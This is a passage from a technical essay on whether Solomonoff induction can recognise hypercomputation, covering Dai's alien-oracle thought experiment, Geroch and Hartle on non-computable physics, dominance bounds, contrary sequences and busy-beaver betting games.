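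Chow replied that he would trust such a machine at some level, but not in the way he trusts that 34 × 27 = 918. His example was the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is consistent exactly when a program that searches for a contradiction in it never halts. If the machine reports that this program never halts, someone who thinks ZFC is inconsistent can answer that the machine is wrong and that its error refutes the physics behind it. Chow sees no experiment that could settle the dispute. He regards direct experimental refutation as the gold standard, and any other reason to believe the machine as weaker evidence.

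Chow's distinction is reasonable if the aim is to be certain of a mathematical theorem. An agent estimating the probability of a physical law doesn't need certainty. A thousand years without an error should raise that probability considerably, even if a determined sceptic could still doubt any particular answer.

Taranovsky (2004) raised a different problem in *On Hypercomputation*. A hypercomputer must by definition accept inputs of any length, including inputs longer than two to the power of the number of particles in the universe. Verifying that a physical procedure solves the halting problem would require checking that it doesn't break down on those inputs. He thought it would be easier to verify what the logician Harvey Friedman called a weak hypercomputer, which solves the halting problem only for programs up to some fixed length. Such a device is compatible with the physical Church-Turing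 thesis, because a Turing machine could imitate it if its program contained the longest-running halting program up to that length and used it as a clock.

Chow pointed out that a Turing machine must also accept inputs of any length. Taranovsky agreed that his argument, if it worked, would show that Turing machines with unlimited memory don't physically exist either. The argument therefore counts against infinite machines in general, not just hypercomputation.

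Chow saw little value in weak hypercomputers. For any open question about whether a program halts, we can build two boxes, one that always answers "halts" and one that always answers "doesn't halt". One of them is a weak hypercomputer for that question, but nobody knows which. He concluded that the distinction between computable and non-computable is the wrong one for working out which mathematical questions people can settle.

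Taranovsky expected any real evidence to come from a successful theory, and thought the idea of aliens with a crystal ball was unrealistic. In his scenario, the theory makes many coherent predictions that depend essentially on infinite sets, and experiments confirm them. Together, the theory and experiments also appear to settle famous mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. People would then accept these results as they accept the four colour theorem, which no one has checked by hand. Chow replied that this would not be much different from the present, since mathematicians already believe, without a proof or a hypercomputer, that ZFC is consistent. As evidence about physics, though, Taranovsky's scenario seems more plausible, because scientists could evaluate the theory as a whole and would not have to trust a device they could not inspect.

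### What physics offers

No experiment supports non-computable physics today. Leitsch and colleagues knew of no test of actual infinity in nature. More recently, Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as an independent personal project, reports that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be physically realizable.

Geroch and Hartle (1986), in *Computability and physical theories*, ask what it would mean for a theory to have non-computable predictions. They call a number measurable if a technician can start from raw materials, follow a finite list of instructions, and determine the number to within any chosen error. A number is computable if a program can determine it to within any chosen error. The raw materials must be unprepared, because otherwise someone could cut two rods to any ratio of lengths and declare that ratio measurable. Every computable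 number is measurable, since the instructions can tell the technician to build a computer, but whether every measurable number is computable is a question about physics.

They argue that in the familiar theories, every measurable number whose value the theory specifies is also computable. Such theories usually consist of differential equations, which a computer can solve step by step. The claim does not cover measurable numbers whose values the theory leaves to experiment. For example, quantum electrodynamics does not specify the value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, so there is no mathematical definition from which to work out whether that constant is computable.

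Suppose, however, that a theory predicted that a certain experiment would yield

$$K = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \alpha_n\, 3^{-n}$$

where α_n is 1 if the n-th program in some list halts and 0 if it doesn't. Like Omega, K is a definite number that no program can calculate to every desired accuracy, because its digits in base three would solve the halting problem. Physicists could still test the prediction. They would measure the quantity to within 10%, work out K to the same accuracy, and compare. To get to 1% they might need new ideas about particular programs, and to get to 0.1% they would need more. Geroch and Hartle think this would be an inconvenience, "far from a disaster for physics".

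Such a test would be lopsided, like the test of the yes-or-no box. A computer can produce better and better lower bounds for K by running the programs in the list. If the measured quantity is smaller than K, precise enough measurements will eventually conflict with one of these bounds. If it is larger, a computer may never be able to detect a conflict.

A number can also look non-computable without being so. Geroch and Hartle give the example

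$$M = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{3^{-n}}{L(n)}$$

where L(n) is the number of steps the n-th program takes to halt, and programs that never halt contribute nothing. It seems that one would have to know which programs halt. But a program that runs for a very long time contributes almost nothing either, so the difference hardly matters. To get M to within 1/100, it is enough to run the first ten programs for 1,000 steps each.

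This example is a warning about the paper's most serious candidate, a version of quantum gravity. In this theory, the predicted value of a quantity is a weighted average over all possible four-dimensional geometries of the universe. One way to calculate the average is to build approximate geometries out of n points, list them all, remove the duplicates, and then let n grow. But no program can decide in every case whether two of these four-dimensional shapes are topologically the same, so none can remove all the duplicates.

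Geroch and Hartle do not claim that the theory's predictions are therefore non-computable. As with M, there might be another way to calculate them. The approximations could be non-computable and still converge to a computable number. Physicists might decide to leave the duplicates in, or the final theory of quantum gravity might be very different from this one. It is also unclear what experiment would measure such an average, since the theory describes the entire universe.

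In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that obeys the ordinary wave equation but whose later shape no program can calculate, even though a program can calculate its starting shape to any accuracy. This is possible because waves in three dimensions can come to a focus, where their height depends on the slopes of the starting wave. Those slopes can be non-computable even when the starting heights are computable.

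This doesn't give us a way to build an oracle. Tiny ripples can change the slopes of a wave a great deal while barely changing its heights, so an experimenter would have to prepare the starting wave with unlimited precision. Geroch and Hartle, who cite the work, say that the experimenter would need considerable power to control the initial conditions in such cases. Real matter is made of atoms, so it can't be prepared that precisely.

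General relativity suggests another possibility, in which a computer performs infinitely many steps while an observer waits a finite time. In a design by Gábor Etesi and István Németi, the computer stays outside a rotating black hole and the observer falls in. In the idealized spacetime, a signal sent at any point in the computer's endless future can reach the observer by a certain moment on the observer's clock. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. If no signal has arrived by that moment, the observer can conclude that the program never halts.

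Taranovsky objects that the computer would need unlimited memory. He considers this less plausible than an ordinary computer with $2^{2^{100}}$ bits of memory, which is already arguably technologically impossible. Overall, he thought that neither general relativity nor non-relativistic quantum mechanics allows hypercomputation, subject to certain limitations, and that nobody knew whether string theory does.

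### Undecidability and a theory of everything

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim much more in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They argue that no purely algorithmic theory can describe all of reality, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. Castanet reported in *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* that they had "mathematically proven" this.

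Faizal and colleagues treat a theory of quantum gravity as a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. If the axioms are consistent and include arithmetic, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements cannot be proved from them. Faizal and colleagues say that these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed state of a black hole. Since no algorithm can derive such facts, they conclude that nature must contain something non-algorithmic, which they represent by adding an external "truth predicate" to the theory. In support, they cite John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human understanding goes beyond formal proof.

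Redden answers that they confuse what a theory can prove with what a program can carry out. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. No program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But any computer can apply the rules to produce the next generation without first working out whether the pattern will settle down. Incompleteness would prevent a simulation only if getting from one state of nature to the next required solving an undecidable problem.

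In the online thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (Denkenberger, 2025), a reader shared a more generous version of the argument, taken from a forum about bad mathematics. In this version, undecidable statements have physical meaning, so people could build something in our universe that corresponds to one, and a simulation would then have to decide it. But to simulate a machine that searches for a proof, the simulation only has to compute the machine's next step. If the search never ends, the simulation never has to determine that.

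The paper also misstates a theorem of Chaitin's, claiming that every sufficiently complex sentence is undecidable in a given formal system. But a system of arithmetic can prove "n = n" for any number n, however complex. Chaitin actually proved that a consistent system cannot prove that any particular string's shortest program is longer than a certain limit. This restricts what we can prove about complexity, but it does not stop a program from producing complex strings.

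By contrast, *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument*, on the website of the journal that published the paper, is sympathetic to the paper's conclusion but asks for a clearer account of "non-algorithmic understanding", which the argument depends on.

Faizal and colleagues also say that undecidable problems in physics provide "empirical backing". One of their examples is whether a quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. No algorithm can answer this for every system in a certain class of models. This is an important theorem, but it was proved mathematically and did not come from a measurement. It also doesn't show that the answer for any single system is uncomputable. As Geroch and Hartle point out, every individual yes-or-no question has a program that prints the right answer, because one program prints "yes" and another prints "no". Evidence for non-computable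 physics would have to come from measurements that bear on infinitely many such questions, as a measurement of K would if physicists could keep improving its accuracy.

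## How the agent explains the evidence away, and what its predictions lose

When an agent gives the true hypothesis a probability of zero, Bayes' rule divides all its belief among the remaining hypotheses, with the most going to those that have fitted the data best. Dai's guard AI ended up believing that the aliens' box had been lucky. An agent that used the universal prior M would find a better explanation. M includes many stand-ins, which are computable hypotheses that fit the data so far as well as the excluded one does, and the best of them don't attribute the data to luck.

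### Chance, stored answers and a time limit

Suppose the box has answered correctly for each of the first thousand programs in some fixed order. If it was tossing coins, the probability of those answers was $2^{-1000}$. Another explanation is a program that stores the thousand answers in a table and prints them. This program fits the answers perfectly, but it is about a thousand bits long, so its prior weight is also about $2^{-1000}$. The agent therefore finds the two explanations about equally probable, and neither gives it any reason to expect the next answer to be right.

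Ord's counting trick gives a much better stand-in, because the stand-in only needs to store a ten-bit count of how many of the thousand programs halt. If the rest of its code takes 300 bits, its weight is $2^{-310}$, and after the test it is $2^{690}$ times more likely than chance.

The count doesn't help with the thousand-and-first program, but a time limit does. A stand-in with a time limit runs each program for K steps and answers "halts" if the program stops within that time and "never halts" otherwise. If K is large enough, it agrees with a true oracle on every program that anyone has checked by running it.

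In 2011 a LessWrong contributor asked whether such a rule could satisfy us forever. In the contributor's example, physicists have a theory that explains all the laws of nature except the value of one constant, such as the fine-structure constant. They work out many of its binary digits, and somebody notices that the n-th digit seems to be 1 exactly when the n-th Turing machine halts on a blank tape. People confirm this for a large number of digits, though they can't confirm all the 0s. The contributor thought we should then take seriously the idea that the digits really follow the halting problem. An agent whose prior includes only computable hypotheses will never do so.

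Another reader replied that "halts within K steps" sounded much simpler than a non-computable universe. The contributor answered that K would have to grow as people checked more digits, making the theory more complex until plain "halts" was simpler.

This answer assumes too quickly that large numbers are complex. The number 3^^^3 is far larger than any number of steps anyone could run, yet it takes five characters to write. Checking by proof makes little difference. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* mentions six-state Turing machines that provably halt, but only after a number of steps so large that writing it requires this up-arrow notation. Such a proof could refute a rule whose K was too small, but adding an arrow to K could repair the rule.

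In the long run, though, the contributor is right. Suppose K exceeds the running time of every halting program of up to n bits. A program given K and n could run all those programs for K steps and print the first string that none of the halting ones outputs. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string, so describing K must take roughly n bits. As the box gives correct answers about longer and longer programs, any computable hypothesis that imitates it must therefore grow without limit, while the hypothesis that it is a true oracle stays the same length in any language that can express it.

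But the imitators grow very slowly. There are about $2^{n+1}$ programs of up to n bits, so adding ten bits to K takes about a thousand times as many programs. If an agent gives a true oracle a prior of $2^{-60}$, sixty correct answers bring the odds to even when coin-tossing is the only alternative. The same answers don't change the odds between the oracle and an imitator with a time limit, because both hypotheses predict them. If we count only the bits needed to describe K, the box might have to be right about every program of up to 60 bits, some two billion billion programs, before the agent preferred the oracle. Nobody could check the hardest of those answers by running the programs.

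A cleverer imitator might look for proofs. In a discussion of Dai's argument, one reader proposed a box that says a program halts if some formal system S has a proof of it shorter than 3^^^3 bits. Another reader described a program P that would fool this box. P searches all the proofs of that length, loops forever if it finds a proof that P halts, and otherwise halts. As long as S proves only truths, there is no such proof, so P halts and the box's answer is wrong. People can work this out without running P, but they have to guess S, and the box might use a stronger system than any they think of.

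The remaining stand-ins attribute the box's success to someone else's computing power. Hal Finney (2005), answering Dai's original post, pointed out that success on problems we had already solved might show only that the box had a good deal more computing power than the human race. For puzzles with easily checked solutions, the aliens might know a fast method. No one has proved that there isn't one, and Finney found this far easier to believe than a true oracle. He added that a box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

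In the 2011 discussion, one sceptic said that even a hypercomputer made at home would not convince him. He would sooner believe that he was living in a simulation whose operator was sending him the answers from a larger but still ordinary computer. (Such an operator might have aims of its own, which matters when someone is trying to deceive the agent.) One reply to such explanations is that, if physics allows oracles, at some point building one would be easier than cheating so elaborately. Each cheat we rule out should then make us more confident in the oracle, but M contains no oracle hypothesis whose probability could rise.

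### Competing with someone who believes in oracles

Yudkowsky's 2009 reply to Dai does not depend on how plausible these stand-ins are. On his reading, M is meant to beat any computable probability distribution you could put over the universe. If your reasoning is computable, it is already among M's hypotheses, even when you are reasoning about things you believe to be non-computable.

So M's hypotheses include a customer who trusts the box, used as a way of predicting what will happen next. Her probabilities for the data go straight into the average that makes up M, and their weight increases whenever she predicts better than the other hypotheses. The objection that M might correctly predict what she will say and still give her claims low probability mistakes her for part of the data, when she is one of the hypotheses M uses to predict it.

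We can use log loss to measure how well she and M predict. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. In base 2, a predictor loses one bit if it gave the outcome a probability of one half, two bits if it gave it one quarter, and nothing if it was certain of it.

Let ρ be any computable rival, and let ρ(x) be the probability it gives to the whole data string x. M is a weighted average in which ρ has weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program for ρ. None of the other terms in the average is negative, so

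$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \rho(x) + K(\rho)$$

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the left side is M's total log loss and the first term on the right is the rival's. M's total loss therefore exceeds the rival's by at most the length of the rival's program, a property called dominance. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives the constant as $2^{-l}$, where l is the length of the code that makes the universal machine imitate the rival's machine.

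Nothing in the proof depends on where x came from. A hostile hypercomputer could work out which bit M thinks less likely and always send that one, so that M guessed wrong every time. M would lose at least one bit on each guess, but a fair coin is a short rival that loses exactly one, so M's total can exceed the coin's by only a constant. Its probabilities must therefore approach one half. (Such an environment can still ruin an agent that has to act on its guesses.)

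Suppose a 200-bit program can capture how the customer thinks about the box. Over a million questions, M loses at most 200 bits more than she does, or 0.0002 bits per question. But the bound is no use over the first hundred questions, since a coin would lose only 100 bits in total. At one question per hour, it is no use for at least the first eight days. A real person's mind would need far more than 200 bits, so the bound might not become useful within her lifetime.

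A result in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes this less worrying. Ebtekar and colleagues define Solomonoff induction relative to all the information an agent has access to, and prove that a rival can outpredict it only to the extent that the rival's code contains further information about the data. Most of what makes a human mind so long to describe, such as childhood memories, has no bearing on which programs halt, so it gives the customer no advantage over M. They also argue that we should compare a learner only with methods we could plausibly use, which excludes clairvoyants.

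Dai accepted the bound with one reservation. He thought that M was not guaranteed to keep up with a person who held beliefs such as "the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100)", where BB is the busy beaver function, without being able to calculate the number. M is guaranteed to keep up in this example, because BB(100) is a single whole number and so some program prints it, although nobody knows which. That program could contain the table of the 100-state machine that runs longest, which takes less than 2,000 bits. But no program can calculate BB(n) for every n, so the theorem doesn't cover a person whose beliefs use ever larger values of BB.

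### One orb, two orbs and a sheet of paper

Bob's orb emits the digits of Omega, and M loses about one bit per digit for ever. Bob does too after the first few digits, because he can't predict the next digit from his true belief about the orb.

Now suppose two orbs emit the same digits, and the data alternate between them, with each digit from the first orb followed by the matching digit from the second. A short rival gives each digit from the first orb a probability of one half and the matching digit from the second a probability of one. After n digits from each orb, this rival has lost n bits, so M has lost at most n bits plus a constant.

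That doesn't quite prove that M learns to expect the repeats, because dominance limits only the total. M is non-computable, so it might conceivably predict the first orb slightly better than the rival does, then lose that gain by predicting the second one worse. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows that if we rescale M's probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to one at each step, the predictor learns any computable pattern hidden in otherwise unstructured data. Without the rescaling, it can fail on very simple patterns.

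In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) report that the earlier convergence proof relies on a private communication, and that they found no public version of it. They prove that the squares of the errors on the predictable bits have a finite sum, so the errors shrink to zero. For some patterns, the sum of the errors still grows without limit, though very slowly.

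So the agent can use the first orb to predict the second, even though none of its hypotheses predicts the first. It can also use an orb to predict some theorems before mathematicians prove them, because a program can read Omega's digits from the data and work out from them which programs halt. Given the digits, this is an ordinary computation, so M includes it. If the predictions keep coming true, the program will get more and more weight in M, and the agent will not treat the successes as coincidences.

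The sheet of paper listing a thousand supposed digits of Omega seems to be a harder case. The person who proposed the example claimed that, however many digits people verify, Solomonoff induction gives the next one only a 50% chance of being correct, because Omega's digits are random. Humans become more confident with each successful check, so they seem to do better.

This would be true of an agent that had never seen the sheet. If the sheet is in the agent's data, the agent can use a short rule that says each check will agree with the sheet. Suppose this rule costs 20 bits more than one that treats the checks as coin tosses. After k successful checks, the odds in favour of the copying rule are

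$$2^{-20} \times 2^{k} = 2^{\,k-20}$$

If these are the only two rules, the agent gives the next check a 50.05% chance of succeeding after ten successes, 75% after twenty, and 99.95% after thirty. The digits of Omega are unpredictable without information about them, but the agent can read them off the sheet.

The claim may still hold for a while in practice. In the story, people verify only a few digits over several generations, and if they never reach twenty, the agent's probability will stay close to one half. But 20 bits is probably too high an estimate for an agent with much experience. An agent that has already seen thousands of documents agree with the things they describe can refer to that pattern in few bits, as Ebtekar and colleagues' version of the theory allows.

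A digit that nobody ever checks is still either right or wrong, and a human who trusts the sheet may hold a true belief about it. M assigns probabilities only to data. The copying rule predicts what a check would show, but if no check ever happens, M has no prediction to get right or wrong. Someone who thinks knowledge includes more than predictions will count this as a real loss, though it doesn't affect the score.

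### What the guard AI should have expected

The same reasoning applies to the aliens' box. The guard AI's data consist of questions, the box's answers and the results of any checks. It can learn that the checks keep agreeing with the answers without learning how the box works. Bauwens and Kuznetsov compare a similar problem to telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is easy to learn even though nobody can write down a realistic probability distribution over films. They prove that when a program can apply a simple rule of this kind within a fixed computable time limit, the total squared error depends on the complexity of the rule and not on that of the inputs.

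M can even predict most of the box's answers in advance. For the first million programs, the counting program needs to store only a 20-bit number. If the rest of its code again takes 300 bits, M's total log loss on a million correct answers is at most 320 bits, whereas the non-computable truth would lose nothing. M therefore loses little here by having excluded the truth, but it would lose about a million bits on a million digits of Omega.

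Dai's story therefore needs a different ending. A guard AI that used M would come to expect the box's next checkable answer to be right, about as confidently as any computable customer would, apart from a fixed number of bits. It couldn't honestly call the results pure chance, though it could still advise against buying the box, for instance because the aliens might have built it to fail later.

The day after Yudkowsky's reply, Dai conceded that a human, assuming humans are computable, couldn't beat M in a prediction game, and that coming to believe in non-computable physics wouldn't seem to help. But he then asked about a human who used a hypercomputer to think with. Dominance covers this person only if the agent sees the hypercomputer's output in time to use it, which leaves only computable reasoning to predict. A customer who consults the box in private could outpredict the guard AI without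 limit. If the guard keeps the boxes off the planet, it also loses the data it needs to keep up.

Dai's complaint that M cannot recognise an oracle also still applied. Demski still hoped for a prior that would explicitly recognise one, given enough evidence, even if it predicted no better than M. In 2012, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked whether an AI that approximated Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other AI we might build, "even though it wouldn't have what we'd consider correct beliefs". When a reader asked whether it could do worse than some other method in a non-computable universe, Dai said yes.

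### Where the guarantee stops

Dominance protects M only against computable rivals, and M itself is not computable. A rival that could consult M could use its predictions in ways that M doesn't cover. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that a more powerful machine can calculate M's predictions, but cannot calculate the best predictor for the hypotheses it allows. She avoids this problem with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. With such an oracle, the best predictor is one of its own hypotheses, so dominance also covers rivals that use its forecasts. This removes the need for ever more powerful machines, but only by assuming another device that nobody could build exactly.

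A buildable machine needs a computable prior, which weakens the case for M. Critics usually complain that Solomonoff induction depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders answer the first complaint by pointing out that priors based on different universal machines dominate one another, so their predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. They answer the second by saying that we can approximate M.

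These answers don't work together. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. If two approximations exclude different sequences, they aren't guaranteed to converge, and may even move towards complete disagreement as they update on the same data. Designers could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences, but that would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which M was supposed to avoid.

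Some protection carries over to real machines. If designers list computable predictors and average them with fixed weights, the proof of dominance works for that average as it does for M, so the machine can never fall far behind any predictor on the list. But the designers choose what goes on the list, and theorems about M don't guarantee that it will include something like the reasoning of a person who trusts the box.

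Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* shows another limitation of computable Bayesians, in predicting each next bit of a computable sequence. Whenever a computable learner can eventually stop making mistakes on every sequence in some class, a computable Bayesian can eventually always give the correct bit a probability above one half on those sequences, but it may never become confident.

Belot's example uses sequences that describe themselves. The number of 0s before the first 1 is the number of a program that generates the whole sequence. A simple learner predicts 0 until the first 1 appears, then finds the program with that number and runs it. It makes only one mistake on any such sequence. Yet no computable prior becomes confident of the right answers on all these sequences. The Bayesian that Belot constructs to imitate this kind of learner gives each bit a probability of almost exactly one half,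 very slightly favouring the learner's prediction. The longer the learner takes to reach its prediction, the less the Bayesian favours it. Such a Bayesian can favour the right bit every time and still have a log loss hardly better than random guessing would give.

Belot also proves that a computable prior which predicts all these sequences correctly in this weaker sense can't give probability one to the set of computable sequences. So a buildable Bayesian that knew for certain that its data were computable may have to leave that knowledge out of its prior to have the greatest learning power. It wouldn't have to believe in oracles, since the probability it gives to non-computable sequences could all come from something like coin-tossing.

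The protection can also disappear if an agent's hypotheses are only models of physics. Suppose its only model of the box is that the box tosses coins. After people have checked a thousand of the box's answers and found them all correct, the agent has lost 1,000 bits. A customer who started with equal probability on "the box tosses coins" and "the checks will agree with the box" has lost about one bit. The second hypothesis is a rule of thumb that doesn't describe what is inside the box, so an agent that considers only physical mechanisms may leave it out.

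M includes it because M includes every program, whether the program simulates a universe or just copies the last answer. A designer might remove programs that don't look like worlds, perhaps to make the agent's beliefs easier to understand. The agent would then lose its guarantee of keeping up with a customer who trusts the box, and Dai's original description of the guard AI could be accurate.

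## Where sound predictions still lead to bad decisions

Dominance limits how many bits M can lose to a computable rival, but not how much harm those losses can do. Ten bits hardly matter when averaged over a million questions. But an agent can lose all ten at once by giving a probability of 1/1,024 to something that then happens, and if it had staked everything on the opposite, it would lose everything despite its good average. Small errors can also change decisions. Probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 get almost the same log loss, but they lead an agent that has to guess 0 or 1 to different guesses.

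### A sequence that always goes the other way

In June 2009, Dai described a guessing game in which a computable player beats M, less than two weeks after conceding that a computable human could not beat M in a prediction game. In each round, the players guess the next bit and score a point if they are right. A hostile hypercomputer again sends whichever bit M gives the lower probability. One player always guesses the bit M gives the higher probability, and the rival always guesses 0.

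The M-based player never scores. The rival scores whenever the M-based player guesses 1. The M-based player must keep returning to that guess, because every guess of 0 produces a 1, and M predicts another 1 after a long enough run of them. The rival's lead therefore grows without limit.

Ebtekar (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, asked whether M-based decisions keep up with every computable rival on arbitrary data. An argument from that discussion shows how fast the rival's lead grows. Each bit of the contrary sequence is the one to which M assigned the lower probability, so M gives the first n bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. If 60% of those bits were 1s, a program could store them in about 0.97 bits each, and M would have to give them a probability of roughly $2^{-0.97n}$, which exceeds that limit. So 0s and 1s must appear about equally often.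 After a million rounds, the rival has been right about 500,000 times and the M-based player has never been right, yet M's log loss is only a fixed number of bits worse than a fair coin's.

M shares this fault with every player that guesses by a fixed rule. Tor Lattimore pointed out to Ebtekar that each such player has a sequence on which it is always wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence. The player's regret over T rounds, meaning its shortfall against the best member of a comparison class, is therefore at least T/2. David Dowe traced such sequences back to a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven.

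Yudkowsky objected that Dai was using the wrong score, because the most elegant proofs about M concern log loss. He compared the game to a row of doors behind which the environment places ladies and tigers so that one decision procedure always picks a tiger. That procedure will do worse than nearly any other, including "always take the door on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this to the devilish environment. Dai replied that Hutter had also proved bounds on the number of wrong guesses. Those bounds assume a computable source, so they don't cover this game. Yudkowsky was unconvinced, and asked whether M's decisions failed in any natural case, without an adversary strictly more intelligent than the player.

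A later LessWrong post, *does solomonoff always win*, shows how much a player's losses depend on the size of its bets. If players may bet any fraction of their money on the next bit at even odds, an M-based player can bet a tiny fraction when it has only a tiny preference. It still loses every bet against the contrary sequence, but the bets shrink so fast that it always keeps at least a fixed fraction of its starting money. If every player must bet exactly one dollar per round, the M-based player loses a dollar each time while the rival roughly breaks even. One commenter thought the one-dollar game was unfair because it turns a negligible preference into a full-sized bet, and wanted to let the player say "I don't know". The reply was that this option is sometimes unavailable in real life.

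Yudkowsky was right that only a hypercomputer could construct the contrary sequence for M. But unlike most results about M, the contrary-sequence result is easier to apply to a machine that someone could build. The machine's guesses are computable, so anyone with a copy of its program and enough computing time can work them out and send the opposite.

A player can defend itself by tossing a coin the adversary can't foresee, which makes it right half the time. But an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to toss one. If it gives the next bit a 50.0001% chance of being 1, guessing 1 looks slightly better than tossing the coin, so it guesses 1 and is wrong again. An agent like AIXI, which also sees its own guesses, would notice that the next bit is always the opposite of its guess. It would conclude that either guess will fail, which is a good reason to leave the game but doesn't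 help it choose a guess if it stays.

### Betting on busy beavers

Dai offered a more natural case the next day. The data are BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, then BB(8) ones and a zero, and so on. In every round, each player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise.

A human who knows how the sequence is made can prove that, after the first few rounds, always betting on 1 is better than always betting on 0. Betting on 0 until the next zero arrives wins 1, while betting on 1 throughout that run earns $2^{-100}$ times its length, which soon becomes enormous. Trying to time the zero doesn't work either, because no program can calculate the later busy beaver numbers.

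The M-based player bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$. Once it has seen a run of BB($2^n$) ones, it gives some weight to short programs that end the next run after twice as many ones, or after three times the square of that number plus four. According to Dai, the player will bet on 0 at every point that can be described this simply, and will be wrong each time. The zero finally comes at a point that takes more than 100 bits to describe, even given all the earlier runs, so the player doesn't bet on it. The human misses that zero too, but hasn't lost all those earlier bets on 0. Over infinitely many runs, the difference between their losses grows without limit.

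This example has no adversary, as Yudkowsky requested, but the player loses very little. A wrong bet forgoes $2^{-100}$, which would be less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar if a payoff of 1 were worth a million dollars. Nor could anyone play long enough to see the pattern. The first three runs have 1, 6 and 107 ones, so they are over after 117 rounds, including the zeros. The fourth has BB(8) ones, too many for any physical player to reach the end.

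Dai foresaw the complaint that the mistakes become too rare, and suggested replacing the busy beaver numbers with a slower-growing sequence, in which each run length is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier ones. This doesn't quite work as he defined it, because nothing guarantees that these numbers exceed $2^{100}$, and in a shorter run always betting on 0 earns more than always betting on 1.

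The human player can't calculate the probability of a zero in a given round, or the expected payoff of betting on it, but she can prove that one strategy has a higher expected payoff than another. Dai argued that a computable decision-maker can therefore use a non-computable probability distribution, as long as it can prove enough about that distribution to compare its options. Demski suggested thinking of such beliefs as incompletely specified, since the player can prove only some facts about them. Dai admitted that when the player can't prove anything either way, she would need a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which he didn't have. In a later LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky found this part of the argument potentially convincing. He allowed that an agent that represented the world in logic might sometimes make better decisions in a world with hypercomputation, though it would not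 better predict what it would see.

The human has been told how the sequence is made and the M-based player hasn't, so the comparison may be unfair. But someone with no such knowledge could still adopt "always bet on 1" by luck. Under log loss, dominance covers lucky rivals as well as informed ones, so it's reasonable to ask whether a similar guarantee is possible for bets.

### Whether a lucky player can beat any prior

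*does solomonoff always win* has a follow-up by the same writer, *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now*, which asks whether any strategy for the one-dollar game can stay within a fixed number of dollars of every rival in its own computability class, as M does for log loss. Both the strategy and its rivals may randomise. One reader suggested comparing a player who always bets on 0 with one who always bets on 1 when the data are coin tosses, but later doubted the argument. The writer took the question to MathOverflow, and later told LessWrong readers that any prior, computable or not, can lose to a suitably chosen human who is "epistemically lucky", linking to a proof there.

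For the one-dollar game, the reader's idea does work, and the proof is short. On a fair coin, every strategy's average winnings are at most zero, however clever it is. The two constant players also average zero, but whichever of them turns out to be luckier is ahead, after n tosses, by an average of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

dollars. That is about 80 dollars after 10,000 tosses and 800 after a million. If some strategy always finished within c dollars of both constant players, it would average at least that amount minus c. For large enough n this is more than zero, which is impossible on a fair coin. So every strategy must sometimes fall further behind one of the two constant players than any fixed limit allows.

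The claim is therefore correct for bets of a fixed size, and it holds for non-computable strategies too, but dominance rules it out for log loss. It also gives us no reason to replace M with another prior, because every prior has the same weakness and nobody knows beforehand which constant player will be lucky. The loss needn't be serious either. Eighty dollars over 10,000 rounds is less than a cent per round, and the average keeps falling as the game continues. Hutter told Ebtekar that some ways of combining rival predictors achieve good bounds for scores other than log loss, though the player generally has to randomise. For a player that won't randomise, the contrary sequence is a much bigger problem, because it costs a full dollar every round.

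### Experiments that look worthless

In the games so far, the player sees the next bit whatever it does. A zero prior does more damage when an agent acts in the world, because the agent also decides what to find out.

The value of an experiment is the difference between choosing after seeing the result and choosing without it:

$$V = \sum_{e} P(e)\,\max_{a} E[U \mid a, e] \;-\; \max_{a} E[U \mid a]$$

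Here e stands for the possible results, a for the available actions and U for the payoff. Suppose that all the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive probability agree on how likely each result is. The result then can't change the agent's beliefs, so the action that was best before the experiment will still be best afterwards, and V is zero. The agent therefore won't give up any payoff to run the experiment, even if it would perfectly distinguish an excluded hypothesis from all the others.

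Suppose the aliens now let an inspector open a box before the sale. The inspection costs 1 unit and shows for certain whether the box is genuine. Buying a genuine box is worth 100 units to Earth, buying a fake loses Earth 10, and declining is worth 0.

| Prior that the box is genuine | Expected payoff without inspection | Expected payoff with a free inspection | Most the agent would pay to inspect |
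|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 5 |

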